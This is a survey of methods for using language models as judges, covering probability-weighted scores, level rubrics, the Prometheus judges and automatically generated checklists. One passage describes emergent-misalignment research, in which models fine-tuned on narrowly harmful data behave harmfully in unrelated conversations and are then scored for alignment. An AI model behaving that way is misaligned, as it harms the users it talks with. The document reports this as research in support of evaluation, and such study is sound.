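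Other studies mostly agree that weighting scores by probability helps. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that weighted ratings matched or beat whole-number ratings on a 10-point scale, with average accuracy up to five percentage points higher. But the method depends on the model's probabilities being informative, and Qwen3 14B's were poorly calibrated. Prometheus, a model trained as a judge, didn't follow the prompts at all. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) reports that weighted scores usually outperform single scores, and that the best score range varies with the judge and the dataset.

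Weighting also works for the yes/no items in a checklist. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends the prompt just before the answer and scores each item as

p = σ(log P(Yes) − log P(No)) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). If the judge is 60% sure that one description mentions the leakproof lid and 95% sure about another, both get a "yes", but their scores are 0.60 and 0.95. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses the same ratio, because a bare yes or no creates many ties and discards most of the information available for ranking.

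### Writing a rationale before the score

In AutoMetrics, Ryan and colleagues changed the procedure in three ways. First, the system turns each axis of variation it found in the rated examples into a criterion, rather than taking the criterion from a person, and a model writes numbered steps for it. Second, the judge writes a brief rationale before its score, where the original form allowed only the number. Third, the software finds the score in this longer reply by scanning backwards from the end, then reads the probabilities of the tokens 1 to 5 at that position and rescales them to add up to 1. The resulting metrics agreed less with people than Single Criterion judges did on most tasks in the paper's comparison of generators, including the coherence of summaries (a τ of 0.105 against 0.194).

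The score can be hard to locate because a rationale may contain other numbers, such as "Step 2" or "5 charts". *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), a study of judges that can read images, therefore looks for the word "Score:" first. It scans backwards only if that fails, which happened in about 1% of replies from one reasoning model.

A larger problem is that the rationale can settle the score before the software reads any probabilities. In symbols, where r is a rationale:

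P(s | text) = Σ P(r | text) × P(s | text, r)

The left side is the judge's overall uncertainty about the score. The software has only P(s | text, r) for the one rationale the judge wrote. Suppose 40% of the judge's rationales mention a weak call to action and are almost always followed by a 3, while the rest are almost always followed by a 4. The overall average is 3.6, but any single reply will give a probability near 1 to either 3 or 4, so its weighted score will be close to one of those whole numbers.

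Wang and colleagues measured this effect. On RewardBench, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's probabilities fell from 0.103 without an explanation to 0.039 after one. Asking for an explanation first lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o's weighted scores only slightly, from 88.0% to 87.4%, but lowered the accuracy of Llama's from 79.3% to 72.7%. When judges gave numerical scores, leaving out the explanation was better in 30 of 40 cases.

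This seems to contradict Chiang and Lee's advice to always ask for an explanation. The studies used different models and data, and they also averaged differently. Chiang and Lee averaged 20 replies, each with its own analysis, so their scores reflected disagreement between the analyses. Wang and colleagues generated one explanation and read the probabilities after it, as AutoMetrics does. They say they didn't test averaging over many explanations. The shop could do this by asking for several complete replies per description, at several times the cost.

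When Chiang and Lee lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.3, the correlation between the original G-Eval prompt's averaged scores and human coherence ratings fell from 0.450 to 0.356, probably because the replies more often repeated the same score. The correlation fell less, from 0.635 to 0.589, when the model wrote an analysis before each score. They averaged only five replies at the lower temperature, but report that using more changes the results little.

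### Scores from 0 to 100 in alignment research

Researchers also use probability-weighted scores to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes it behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) had GPT-4o score responses from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, then averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability of its number token. A response counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, thresholds taken from earlier work.

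Weighting can change which side of the threshold a response falls on. If the judge gives a 55% chance to an alignment score of 28 and 45% to 34, the most likely score counts as misaligned, but the weighted score of 30.7 doesn't. Wang and colleagues found some support for weighting on a scale this long when they asked GPT-4o for scores from 1 to 99. Its most likely scores still tied on 20% of RewardBench pairs, and weighting raised accuracy from 81.7% to 86.7%. That was below the 88.0% GPT-4o reached on the nine-point scale, so a longer scale isn't necessarily more precise.

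A scale of 0 to 100 also limits which models can serve as judges. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for emergent misalignment, accepts a judge only if the model has a single token for each score, exposes the probabilities of its first output token and can answer without reasoning first. If a model splits 85 into "8" and "5", the first token doesn't identify the score.

### Reasoning models

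Newer models often don't meet these requirements. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, OpenAI's base GPT-5 models return no token probabilities for such requests, and GPT-6 Astra rejects them. Later GPT-5 versions return probabilities for at most five tokens, compared with 20 for the previous generation. Five tokens can cover a scale from 1 to 5, but only a small part of a scale from 0 to 100. The benchmark therefore excludes these models, even though they may judge well.

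There is little direct evidence on whether weighting or generated steps still help models that reason at length before answering. Long reasoning probably narrows the spread of the final score probabilities at least as much as a short explanation does, so weighting would add little to a single reply. Generated steps may also help less when a model can plan its own. But reasoning seems to help more than either technique. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* found that judges were more accurate and less prone to bias when they reasoned first, and that adding examples or rubrics to the prompts of non-reasoning judges didn't close the gap. On a multilingual benchmark, the reasoning judge scored 84.45 and the non-reasoning one 75.57.

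Repeated sampling works with any model, because it needs only the replies. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), which gave language models personality-style questionnaires, averaged 30 replies per question because only seven of its 25 models returned token probabilities. For the web shop, 20 replies on each of ten criteria for 3,000 descriptions would come to 600,000 replies, and the shop would have to pay for the reasoning in each one. It would make sense to first test, on the 80 rated descriptions, whether the average agrees with the votes better than a single reply does.

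## Rubrics that describe each score level, and judges trained to use them

Weighting the possible scores gives the web shop a finer number, but it doesn't define what a 3 means. One judge might give a 3 to a competent but dull product description, while another might reserve it for one with a factual error. A level rubric is meant to prevent this by describing each score in words. A language model can write these descriptions, and researchers have trained models specifically to grade with them.

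### Writing the five levels

Ryan and colleagues' AutoMetrics makes level rubrics by adding one step to Single Criterion. A model receives each axis of variation with the task description and the rated examples, and describes each score from 1 to 5. AutoMetrics produces five of these rubrics by default.

The researchers built this step with DSPy, an open-source Python library for programs that call language models. Instead of writing out a full prompt, a DSPy developer writes a signature, which declares the inputs, the outputs and a short instruction. Shortened and reworded, the signature for this step looks like this:

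```python
class WriteRubric(dspy.Signature):
    """Write a 1-to-5 rubric for this metric."""
    task_description = dspy.InputField()
    good_examples = dspy.InputField()
    bad_examples = dspy.InputField()
    metric_title = dspy.InputField()
    metric_description = dspy.InputField()

    score_one_description = dspy.OutputField()
    # ...and one output field each for scores 2 to 5
```

DSPy turns the signature into a prompt that lists the fields and includes the inputs. It then splits the model's reply into the five named outputs, so the program doesn't have to find the five descriptions in a block of text. DSPy can also search for a better instruction if it is given labelled examples.

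A weakness of the signature is that it groups examples only as good or bad, so the model has to make up levels 2, 3 and 4 from the two extremes. The shop's votes couldn't fill this gap, since a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can't mark a description as middling.

### Do the boundaries track quality?

The generated rubric for "cultural and local integration" in travel plans separates its levels mostly by counting:

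| Score | Local experiences | Food and dining | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | Not mentioned |
| 2 | 1–2, generic | Vague | None |
| 3 | 1–2, specific | 1–2 | Few |
| 4 | 3–4 | 2–3 | 1–2 |
| 5 | 5 or more | 3 or more, in detail | 3 or more |

The step from 2 to 3 probably tracks quality, because the number of experiences stays the same but the plan has to name a particular place instead of suggesting something like "visiting a market". The higher levels mainly require more of everything, so a weekend plan with two well-chosen outings can score at most 3 for experiences, while an overstuffed plan can reach 5. Links are even easier to count, but a judge that can't open web pages can't tell whether they work.

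One plan in the dataset shows how counting can mislead. The user wanted to visit Hong Kong and spend less money, but the plan recommended Michelin-starred restaurants, naming three with their cuisines. That roughly fits the description of level 5, but the plan's human rating was 1. The model that wrote the rubric had probably seen this plan, because level 1 includes "luxury dining for a budget trip" as an example of an irrelevant suggestion. However, the rubric has no rule for a plan that matches parts of both levels.

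Some evidence also suggests that the levels added little. In the same run, AutoMetrics gave this rubric a weight of 0.196 in the final score and gave 0.193 to the overlapping Single Criterion metric for "cultural and local experiences", which has no levels. AutoMetrics uses a regression method in which a metric's weight is proportional to its correlation with the ratings in the training set, so the two metrics tracked those ratings almost equally well. However, the training set had only 37 plans.

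Other generated rubrics have different problems. The one for customer reviews in product descriptions allows one or two quotes at levels 2, 4 and 5, and gives a description with five or more quotes a 1. The levels differ mostly in how specific and relevant the quotes are, which matters more to a shop than their number but is harder to judge. A rubric for simplified sentences goes from "somewhat clear" through "mostly clear" and "clear" to "exceptionally clear", so the judge has almost as much to decide as with a bare scale from 1 to 5.

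Level 2 of a rubric for the airline agent describes an agent that gets baggage allowances right for some membership tiers but not others. This level is hard to apply because it describes the agent's record over many conversations. The judge scores one conversation at a time, usually with one customer in one tier.

Counting works well when the quality being scored is itself a count. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025), a report on a small Indian language model, includes a rubric for subject–verb agreement that defines each level by the percentage of sentences with correct or incorrect agreement. But level 1 covers texts with errors in 81% to 100% of sentences, and level 2 covers 50% to 79%, so a text with errors in four of its five sentences (80%) has no level. Ordinary code could find gaps like this before anyone used the rubric.

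### Prometheus

Even a clear rubric needs a judge that can follow it. In 2023, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, found that the largest open models they tried were poor at grading by custom rubrics. GPT-4 was better, but OpenAI could change it at any time, and grading 1,000 items for four model families in several sizes could cost over $2,000. They therefore trained a small open model to do the job, using data that GPT-4 generated:

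1. The researchers wrote 50 level rubrics by hand.
2. GPT-4 looked at four of them at a time, invented a new one and paraphrased it. After ten rounds, there were 1,000 rubrics.
3. GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions to suit each rubric, such as a city planner's request for ways to reduce traffic.
4. For each instruction, GPT-4 wrote five responses, one to deserve each score from 1 to 5, with feedback explaining the score. It also wrote a second top-scoring response to serve as a reference answer.

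This produced 100,000 graded responses, with 20,000 at each score so that the judge wouldn't learn to favour any one score. Each response's score is the one GPT-4 wrote it to match, and no person graded the responses.

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama-2-Chat. The resulting judge, Prometheus, receives an instruction, a response, a rubric and a reference answer. It writes feedback and then a whole-number score from 1 to 5.

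### Seen and unseen rubrics

The table shows Pearson correlations for the 13-billion-parameter model. In the first two rows, the standard is the score GPT-4 was aiming for. In the other three rows, it is the score GPT-4 gave to responses from real chatbots, so the last column shows how well GPT-4 agreed with itself when it graded them again.

| Test | Llama-2-Chat | Prometheus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
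| Rubrics from training, new instructions | 0.441 | 0.861 | 0.742 |
| 50 new rubrics | 0.450 | 0.860 | 0.743 |
| Vicuna Bench | 0.211 | 0.466 | 0.925 |
| MT-Bench | −0.020 | 0.473 | 0.952 |
| FLASK | 0.265 | 0.467 | 0.835 |

Prometheus did as well on new rubrics as on the ones it had trained on, but this is limited evidence that it generalises, because most of the test doesn't require reading the rubric. A version of the 7-billion-parameter model trained without any rubrics still reached a correlation of 0.745 on the new ones, compared with 0.847 for the full version. A response that GPT-4 wrote to be bad is probably recognisable as bad under many criteria. The reference answer mattered more than the rubric, since leaving it out lowered the correlation to 0.626.

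Prometheus had trained on 100,000 examples of how GPT-4 writes a "2" or a "4", which helps explain why it recovered GPT-4's intended scores better than GPT-4 did. That training is less useful for scoring responses from other models. Kim and colleagues suggest that the correlations in the last three rows are lower because the instructions were long and detailed in training but short in those benchmarks.

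The comparison with human scores is much smaller. Crowdworkers scored 45 responses, each with its own rubric. Prometheus's scores had a correlation of 0.897 with theirs, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5. With 45 items, the 95% interval around 0.897 runs from roughly 0.82 to 0.94, which is too wide to show whether Prometheus or GPT-4 agrees more closely with people. The sample left out code and mathematics. It also included responses that GPT-4 had written to span the whole scale, and a wide spread of quality makes a high correlation easier to reach.

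Training improved the 13-billion-parameter model much less on two collections of human preferences than on GPT-4's own data, where the correlation nearly doubled. On HHH Alignment, which has 221 pairs of responses that differ in qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, the model's agreement with people rose from 73.8% to 79.2%. On human judgments of MT-Bench answers, it rose from 52.3% to 57.7%. GPT-4 reached 88.7% on HHH Alignment and 63.9% on the MT-Bench judgments.

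### Prometheus 2

The first Prometheus could only score one response at a time. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) built *Prometheus 2* to also choose between two responses. They paired the five responses to each instruction in all ten possible ways and counted the response with the higher intended score as the winner of each pair. GPT-4 then wrote feedback comparing the two. For these comparisons, the judge sees the description of the criterion but not the five score levels.

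Training one model on both kinds of data worked poorly, so they trained two copies of the same model, one to score and one to compare, and merged them. In the simplest version, each weight in the merged model is an average:

θ = αθₛ + (1 − α)θ꜀

Here θₛ is the weight in the scoring model, θ꜀ is the corresponding weight in the comparing model, and α sets the balance between them. The released version also discards a random share of the changes that training made to each model's weights and scales up the rest before averaging.

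With Mixtral 8x7B as the starting model, merging the weights of a model trained on scoring and one trained on comparisons worked better than training a single model on both. The merged model's scores had an average correlation of 0.670 with GPT-4's on three benchmarks, compared with 0.625 after training on scoring alone and 0.595 after joint training. Its average agreement with human preferences was 79.2%, compared with 75.4% after training on comparisons alone and 75.3% after joint training. Merging two scoring models brought no such gain, so the benefit doesn't come simply from averaging two models. The researchers' best guess is that scoring and comparing are similar enough for the weights to combine but different enough for each to add something.

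This training also made the judge less flexible. Prometheus 2 can score a response from 1 to 5 or pick the better of two, but the researchers warn that it may not handle a 10-point scale or a checklist.

### Agreement with GPT-4 and agreement with people

Most of the Prometheus results use GPT-4 as the standard, but FLASK also has human scores for the same responses. The table gives Pearson correlations from the Prometheus 2 study. Auto-J is another open judge, trained on both scoring and comparing responses.

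| Judge | With GPT-4 | With Claude 3 Opus | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B, before training | 0.483 | 0.495 | 0.420 |
| Auto-J | 0.430 | 0.370 | 0.473 |
| Prometheus 13B | 0.462 | 0.470 | 0.449 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.659 | 0.626 | 0.555 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.736 | – | 0.573 |
| GPT-4 | – | 0.736 | 0.679 |

Training on GPT-4's data raised Mixtral's correlation with people from 0.420 to 0.555. But agreement with GPT-4 is an unreliable guide to which judge will agree best with people. Prometheus 13B agreed with both proprietary models more than Auto-J did, but with people slightly less. Claude 3 Opus agreed with GPT-4 much more than Prometheus 2 did, but was hardly any closer to the human scores.

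A little algebra shows how weak the guarantee is. If a judge's correlation with GPT-4 is a, and GPT-4's correlation with people is b, then the judge's correlation with people can be anywhere in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

For Prometheus 2, a is 0.659 and b is 0.679, so its agreement with people could be anywhere from about −0.10 to almost 1. We can therefore infer almost nothing about its agreement with people from its agreement with GPT-4 without collecting human scores.

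The same figures count against the idea that Prometheus 2 merely copies its teacher. If its scores were related to human scores only through GPT-4's, their expected correlation with human scores would be ab, or 0.447, but the actual correlation was 0.555. Noise in GPT-4's scores could explain some of the difference, and Mixtral's earlier training may already have given it some information about human standards.

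Still, a judge like this is unlikely to lose its teacher's preferences. If GPT-4 rates confident answers higher, its examples of a 5 will tend to sound confident, and no human rating in the data will correct that. One could test this directly by training the same model on labels from GPT-4, from another model and from people, then comparing all three versions with new human ratings. The judge can also develop faults of its own. Crowdworkers preferred the first Prometheus's feedback to GPT-4's 59% of the time, but when they rejected it, it was mainly because it was too critical.

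### Judges since Prometheus 2

Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *M-Prometheus*, reused the 1,000 rubrics to train judges for several languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the new examples, because it was more fluent than GPT-4 in languages other than English. Half of the instructions came without a reference answer, which would suit the web shop. The judges started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, so the paper can compare each one with its untrained version. It reports accuracy on RewardBench and Kendall's τ with human rankings of translated book excerpts:

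| Judge | RewardBench | Literary translation (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 74.1% | 0.319 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.2% | 0.177 |
| M-Prometheus 7B | 76.8% | 0.435 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 82.4% | 0.311 |
| M-Prometheus 14B | 79.7% | 0.479 |
| GPT-4o | 86.0% | 0.394 |

On RewardBench, training made both Qwen models slightly worse, and even the untrained 7B model beat the much larger Prometheus 2. A specialised judge can therefore fall behind the next generation of general models quite quickly. But training helped a lot on literary translation, where both trained judges beat GPT-4o. Much of that improvement probably came from training on examples of graded translations. A 7B version trained with these examples reached 0.422, while one trained with general data in five extra languages reached 0.337. Training therefore seems most useful where general models are weak and the training data resemble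 the task.

Ryan and colleagues also gave their generated rubrics to M-Prometheus 14B, which agreed with people less than the general-purpose Qwen3-32B did on most tasks. On the product descriptions, M-Prometheus had a τ of 0.201 and Qwen3-32B had 0.303. They also cite R3, a 2025 project that calls its judges "rubric-agnostic reward models", a name that reflects the same aim of grading by whatever rubric the user supplies.

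Researchers still use the Prometheus family in 2026, mostly as a baseline. *BoRP* (2026) rewrites an expert rubric into the Prometheus format, with one sentence for the criterion and one description per score. It runs M-Prometheus 14B on a single GPU at 6,200 chat sessions an hour. When software can't find a score in the reply, which happens in less than 0.5% of cases, it records a 3. At that speed, the shop could grade 3,000 descriptions on five rubrics in about two and a half hours.

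*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) uses Prometheus with a single rubric that covers seven qualities, including accuracy, depth, clarity and safety, so an answer that is accurate but confusing fits two of its score levels. The rubric is also the sort of generic standard that Prometheus was meant to replace.

Decision models, a newer kind of judge, take a text and a rubric and return a probability for each permitted answer, with no written feedback. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compares two of them, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive general-purpose models on nine sets of human judgments. In one of its modes, the Decider was significantly more accurate than a general-purpose judge in 8 of 27 comparisons and significantly less accurate in 5. The general-purpose judges cost at least 18 times as much.

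On essays by English learners, the Decider gave exactly the human score up to 51.0% of the time, about as often as one human rater matched the others (51.4%). The best general-purpose judge matched the human score 29.8% of the time. Human raters gave 36% of their scores at level 4 or 5, compared with no more than about 4% for Jev and the general-purpose judges. The raters may have followed conventions that aren't in the written levels, such as how many slips a top essay can contain. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* suggests testing this by adding a sample essay for each level and describing the levels by observable features.

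It isn't known why the Decider did so well on the essays. Its training data include human ratings and an undisclosed number of examples labeled by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may have picked up some of that model's preferences. Some of the human ratings are from HelpSteer2, where the Decider matched the human score 63.1% of the time. Guessing the same score every time would match it 60.0% of the time, more often than Jev or any of the general-purpose judges did. But the Decider's small lead on HelpSteer2 isn't evidence that it can apply an unfamiliar rubric, because it had trained on ratings from that dataset.

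## Writing and refining a checklist for each prompt

A level rubric applies the same five descriptions to every product in the shop, while a checklist rubric has its own yes/no items for each prompt. Answering each item is easier than choosing a score from 1 to 5, but the result depends heavily on whether the model picks the right items.

### Scoring a checklist

In symbols, the standard checklist score is

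score = Σ wₖvₖ / Σ max(wₖ, 0)

where wₖ is the weight of item k, and vₖ is 1 if the judge marks the item as met and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a checklist has three items, with weights of 5, 3 and 1. A response that passes the first and third scores (5 + 1) / (5 + 3 + 1) = 6/9, or about 0.67.

With these weights, failing the most important item lowers the score more than failing the other two together. This stops being true as more low-weight items are added. If a checklist has one item worth 5 points and 20 worth 1 point each, a response can fail the important item and still score 20/25, or 0.8.

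Where faults carry negative weights, a bad response can score below zero. Models don't always get the signs right. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) includes a checklist that Qwen3-14B wrote for a question from someone in labour at a rural health post. All ten items describe good behaviour, but the model gave five of them, such as not downplaying the urgency, negative points as if they were faults. The positive items total 17 points and the negative ones −17, so an answer that meets all ten scores 0. Mistakes like this probably help explain why physicians' answers to 300 health questions averaged −0.035 under the model's checklists and 0.366 under checklists written by physicians.

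Judges also get single items wrong. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 mini's yes/no verdicts with those of experts on more than 3,400 response-item pairs. Cohen's κ was 0.581, which is only moderate agreement. But the task is hard for people too. On a subset of 367 items, the researchers agreed with the experts less (κ = 0.281) than GPT-5 mini did (κ = 0.455).

### RubricBench

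*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, March 2026) tests whether models pick the right items. It has 1,147 pairs of answers from existing collections such as HelpSteer3, which already mark one answer in each pair as better. The researchers kept a pair if it met at least one of these conditions:

- The request has several requirements, some of them unstated. An explanation of blockchain for someone's grandparents, for example, should avoid jargon.
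- The worse answer looks better because it is at least 1.5 times as long, has neater formatting or sounds more confident.
- The final answers alone don't settle which response is better, and the reasoning that judge models wrote about the pair contained at least two kinds of error.

Two annotators then independently wrote a checklist for each request without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Most of the merged checklists have four to six items.

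Each judge had to pick the better answer in three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the request, and with the human rubric. The table shows how often it picked the answer that people preferred.

| Judge | No rubric | Self-written rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
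| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

All seven judges did better with human rubrics than with rubrics they wrote themselves, by 22 to 28 points (27 for DeepSeek-V3.2). Writing a rubric first helped DeepSeek a lot, but it helped most of the others by less than five points.

Random guessing would get 50%, so two of these judges did worse than chance without a rubric. These results don't reflect ordinary use, because the researchers chose many of the pairs for having a worse answer that looks better. A judge with a mild preference for long answers will fail on such pairs even if that preference usually does little harm. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, June 2026) also tested GPT-OSS-120B on three general benchmarks with more typical pairs. It averaged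 87.0% without a rubric, and writing its own rubrics first lowered this to 78.5%.

People also judge less accurately with rubrics written by models, so the problem isn't only how models apply them. Zhang and colleagues had two people judge 100 of the pairs. These judges were right 92% of the time with human rubrics but only 61% with rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini itself was right 83% of the time with human rubrics and 54% with its own. The gap may also persist in newer models. In Sun and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 scored 61.1% without a rubric and 60.3% with its own. Neither study tested a GPT-6 model.

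### What the generated checklists get wrong

One request in RubricBench reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". It gives no interest rate, so the human-written checklist requires the answer to point out that the rate is missing and ask for it. The generated checklist checks the arithmetic, so it passes an answer that assumes a rate of 3% and fails one that asks for the rate, because that answer gives no number.

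The same thing happens with requests that a model should refuse. On the safety pairs, Gemini 3 Flash was right 25.3% of the time with its own checklists and 91.3% with the human ones. The generated items tend to reward doing what the user asked, while the human items require a refusal.

Zhang and colleagues measured such differences by matching generated items with human ones. Rubric recall is the share of human items that at least one generated item matches. The hallucination rate is the share of generated items that match no human item. Across five ways of writing checklists, recall ranged from 26.3% to 53.8% and the hallucination rate from 54.1% to 76.2%.

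The low recall is more worrying than the hallucination rate. "Hallucination" is a harsh name for an item that the human annotators didn't include, since the item may still be sensible. The rate also depends heavily on the length of the list. One method averaged 15.4 items per request and had a hallucination rate of 72.6%. Even if it had matched every item in a five-item human checklist, with one generated item for each, the rate would have been 68%. The matching is also imperfect. A language model did it, and people agreed with its decisions on 79% of a sample of 200.

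More computing time didn't help. With 32 rubrics sampled per request instead of four, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash's stayed around 57%, presumably because a model that keeps overlooking the missing interest rate will overlook it in the extra checklists too. Asking the model to revise its rubric changed accuracy by less than a point in most cases. But when given two items from each human checklist, Gemini reached 75.4%, and with eight it reached 85.3%.

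Even with the human rubrics, the judges were wrong at least about 15% of the time. Some counted the items passed and ignored which ones were essential. Others noted in their reasoning that an answer failed a requirement, then chose it anyway because it explained things better. Weighting the items could help with the first problem, but RubricBench's human checklists are unweighted.

### Learning items from preferred and rejected answers

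Sun and colleagues argue that self-written rubrics fail because they describe good answers in general. Nearly every competent answer is clear and fairly complete, so items about clarity and completeness can't distinguish between two answers of similar quality. Several methods therefore give the model more input than the prompt alone.

*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of answers in which one is already labelled as better. A language model sees the prompt, both answers and the label, and writes a rubric with two kinds of item. Hard rules are explicit requirements, such as "fewer than two paragraphs", and principles are general qualities, such as original phrasing. The model then judges the pair using its own rubric, and the researchers discard the rubric if the verdict contradicts the label.

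This filter is weaker than it sounds, because the model has already seen the label it has to reproduce. If the preferred travel mug description starts with a question, "opens with a question" will pass. The researchers then trained one 8-billion-parameter model to write rubrics from the prompt alone and another to judge with them. On ten sets of pairs, the two models averaged 70.1%, compared with 57.7% when the untrained model did both jobs. But this comparison changes the judge as well as the rubrics, so it doesn't show how much the better rubrics contributed. Also, reward models rather than people labelled the better answers in the science and medical data.

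Support Vector Rubrics, or SVR, doesn't write a new checklist for each prompt. It builds a bank of about 1,000 criteria and learns which to use:

1. A language model looks at a pair of answers and proposes criteria that the preferred one meets better than the rejected one.
2. For each criterion i, a judge marks both answers as pass or fail and picks the better one. This gives a number zᵢ between −1.25 and 1.25, which is positive if the criterion favours answer A.
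3. A small neural network reads the prompt and gives each criterion a relevance αᵢ, which is zero for most of them. Each criterion also has a fixed weight wᵢ. Answer A wins if F = Σ αᵢwᵢzᵢ is positive, and training adjusts α and w to make F favour the preferred answers.
4. The method collects the pairs that F gets wrong or barely gets right. The language model writes a plausible but worse answer for each, proposes new criteria to separate the answers, and the cycle repeats.

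SVR is named after support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary depends only on the examples nearest to it. After three rounds, SVR selects six criteria for a new prompt without using any answers.

With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, SVR scored 82.8% on RubricBench, almost the same as human rubrics in Sun and colleagues' run (83.1%) and far above self-written ones (59.0%). Four other judges scored between 77.4% and 82.4% with the same bank. SVR still trailed human rubrics on safety, at 83.8% compared with 92.5%.

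SVR may not have learned to write rubrics as well as people do. It was trained on HelpSteer3, which is also one of RubricBench's sources. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared long word sequences with the benchmarks, but the remaining examples still reflect the preferences of HelpSteer3's annotators. On the three general benchmarks, SVR raised the judge's average only from 87.0% to 87.2%.

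The content of the criteria also seems to matter surprisingly little. SVR scored 81.5% with a single criterion per prompt. About a quarter of the pairs in RubricBench involve code, and SVR gets 83.4% of those right, yet coding criteria account for only 32 of the 45,693 selections that Sun and colleagues count. Criteria about safety, such as whether a refusal is clear, account for almost a third of selections, although only 7% of the pairs are about safety. SVR may therefore have learned general preferences that happen to suit this benchmark. Testing it on difficult pairs from a source unrelated to HelpSteer3 would help show whether it has.

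### Borrowing rubrics from similar prompts

For a new health question, RubricRAG instead finds the 20 most similar questions in a collection and shows the model their physician-written rubrics as examples. The name refers to retrieval-augmented generation, the technique of looking up relevant text before writing.

Dhole and Agichtein scored a physician's answer to each of 300 questions twice, once with the generated rubric and once with the physicians' own. The two sets of scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.426 when Qwen3-14B wrote the rubrics without examples, 0.466 when it saw rubrics from random questions, and 0.545 when it saw rubrics from similar ones. The examples also made the lists more repetitive. A typical list gives points for advising a transfer to hospital and deducts points for not advising it, so the same advice counts twice.

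These correlations are computed across answers to different questions, so they don't show whether the rubric would correctly rank several answers to one question. The benefit may also be smaller for stronger models. Tkachenko and colleagues gave expert rubrics from other tasks in the same dataset to GPT-5.1 and saw no improvement, though its prompt already contained detailed advice on writing criteria. The web shop couldn't use RubricRAG until it had a collection of good checklists to retrieve from.

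### Recursive decomposition

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), a method from Meta that needs neither labels nor expert rubrics. A model reads eight sample answers to the prompt, four each from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and proposes checklist items. If more than two of the eight answers pass an item, the model splits it into narrower ones. For example, it might split "describes the mug's benefits" into "says that the lid is leakproof" and "says how long coffee stays hot".

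RRD drops an item if it favours an answer from a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over one from GPT-4o. It also drops items that repeat others, and stops after 15 rejections. Finally, it adjusts the weights so that related items don't count twice. Shen and colleagues show that a limit on the judge's error rate shrinks as this ratio grows:

(wᵀμ)² / (wᵀΣw)

Here w holds the weights, μ holds how informative each item is, and Σ describes how the items' errors vary together. Estimating μ would require labels, so RRD uses only Σ and sets w = Σ^(−1/2)·1, where 1 is a list of ones. Suppose three items have equal variance, the first two have a correlation of 0.8, and the third is independent. The first two get weights of 1/√1.8, or about 0.75, and the third gets 1. If all three were equally informative, weights of 0.56, 0.56 and 1 would maximize the ratio, so RRD corrects only part of the double counting.

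On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs of GPT-4o answers, GPT-4o judged correctly 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% of the time with rubric items it had written from the prompt alone. When it read sample answers before writing the items, its accuracy rose to 66.8%. RRD reached 70.0% with equal weights and 73.3% with the adjusted weights, so most of the improvement over the prompt-only items came from reading sample answers.

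RRD did much worse on RubricBench. Sun and colleagues had no code to run, so they rebuilt RRD from its paper. Their version scored 57.6%, slightly below self-written rubrics. It also needed 273,232 judgments of sample answers for the 1,147 prompts, or about 238 per prompt, before it judged any of the benchmark's pairs.

### Rubricon

Rubricon, published in October 2026, builds on RRD's comparison of strong and weak models. All four of its authors work for a company, Handshake AI. It starts with five sample answers from GPT-5.1 and three from Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5 mini checks each answer against each item three times, and the software calculates the item's strong–weak edge:

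e(c) = (pass rate of the strong model's answers) − (pass rate of the weak model's answers)

Suppose the prompt asks for a description of the travel mug. The strong model's answers get 5 × 3 = 15 checks, and the weak model's get 3 × 3 = 9.

| Item | Strong model | Weak model | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the lid is leakproof | 12/15 | 3/9 | 0.47 |
| Names the product | 15/15 | 9/9 | 0 |
| Is under 60 words | 3/15 | 6/9 | −0.47 |

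Rubricon treats the first item as useful, the second as uninformative and the third as misleading. It uses the edge in a three-stage process.

In the generation step, GPT-5.1 writes five rubrics and labels each item critical, major or minor, with weights of 5, 3 and 1 respectively. The software keeps the rubric with the highest average edge.

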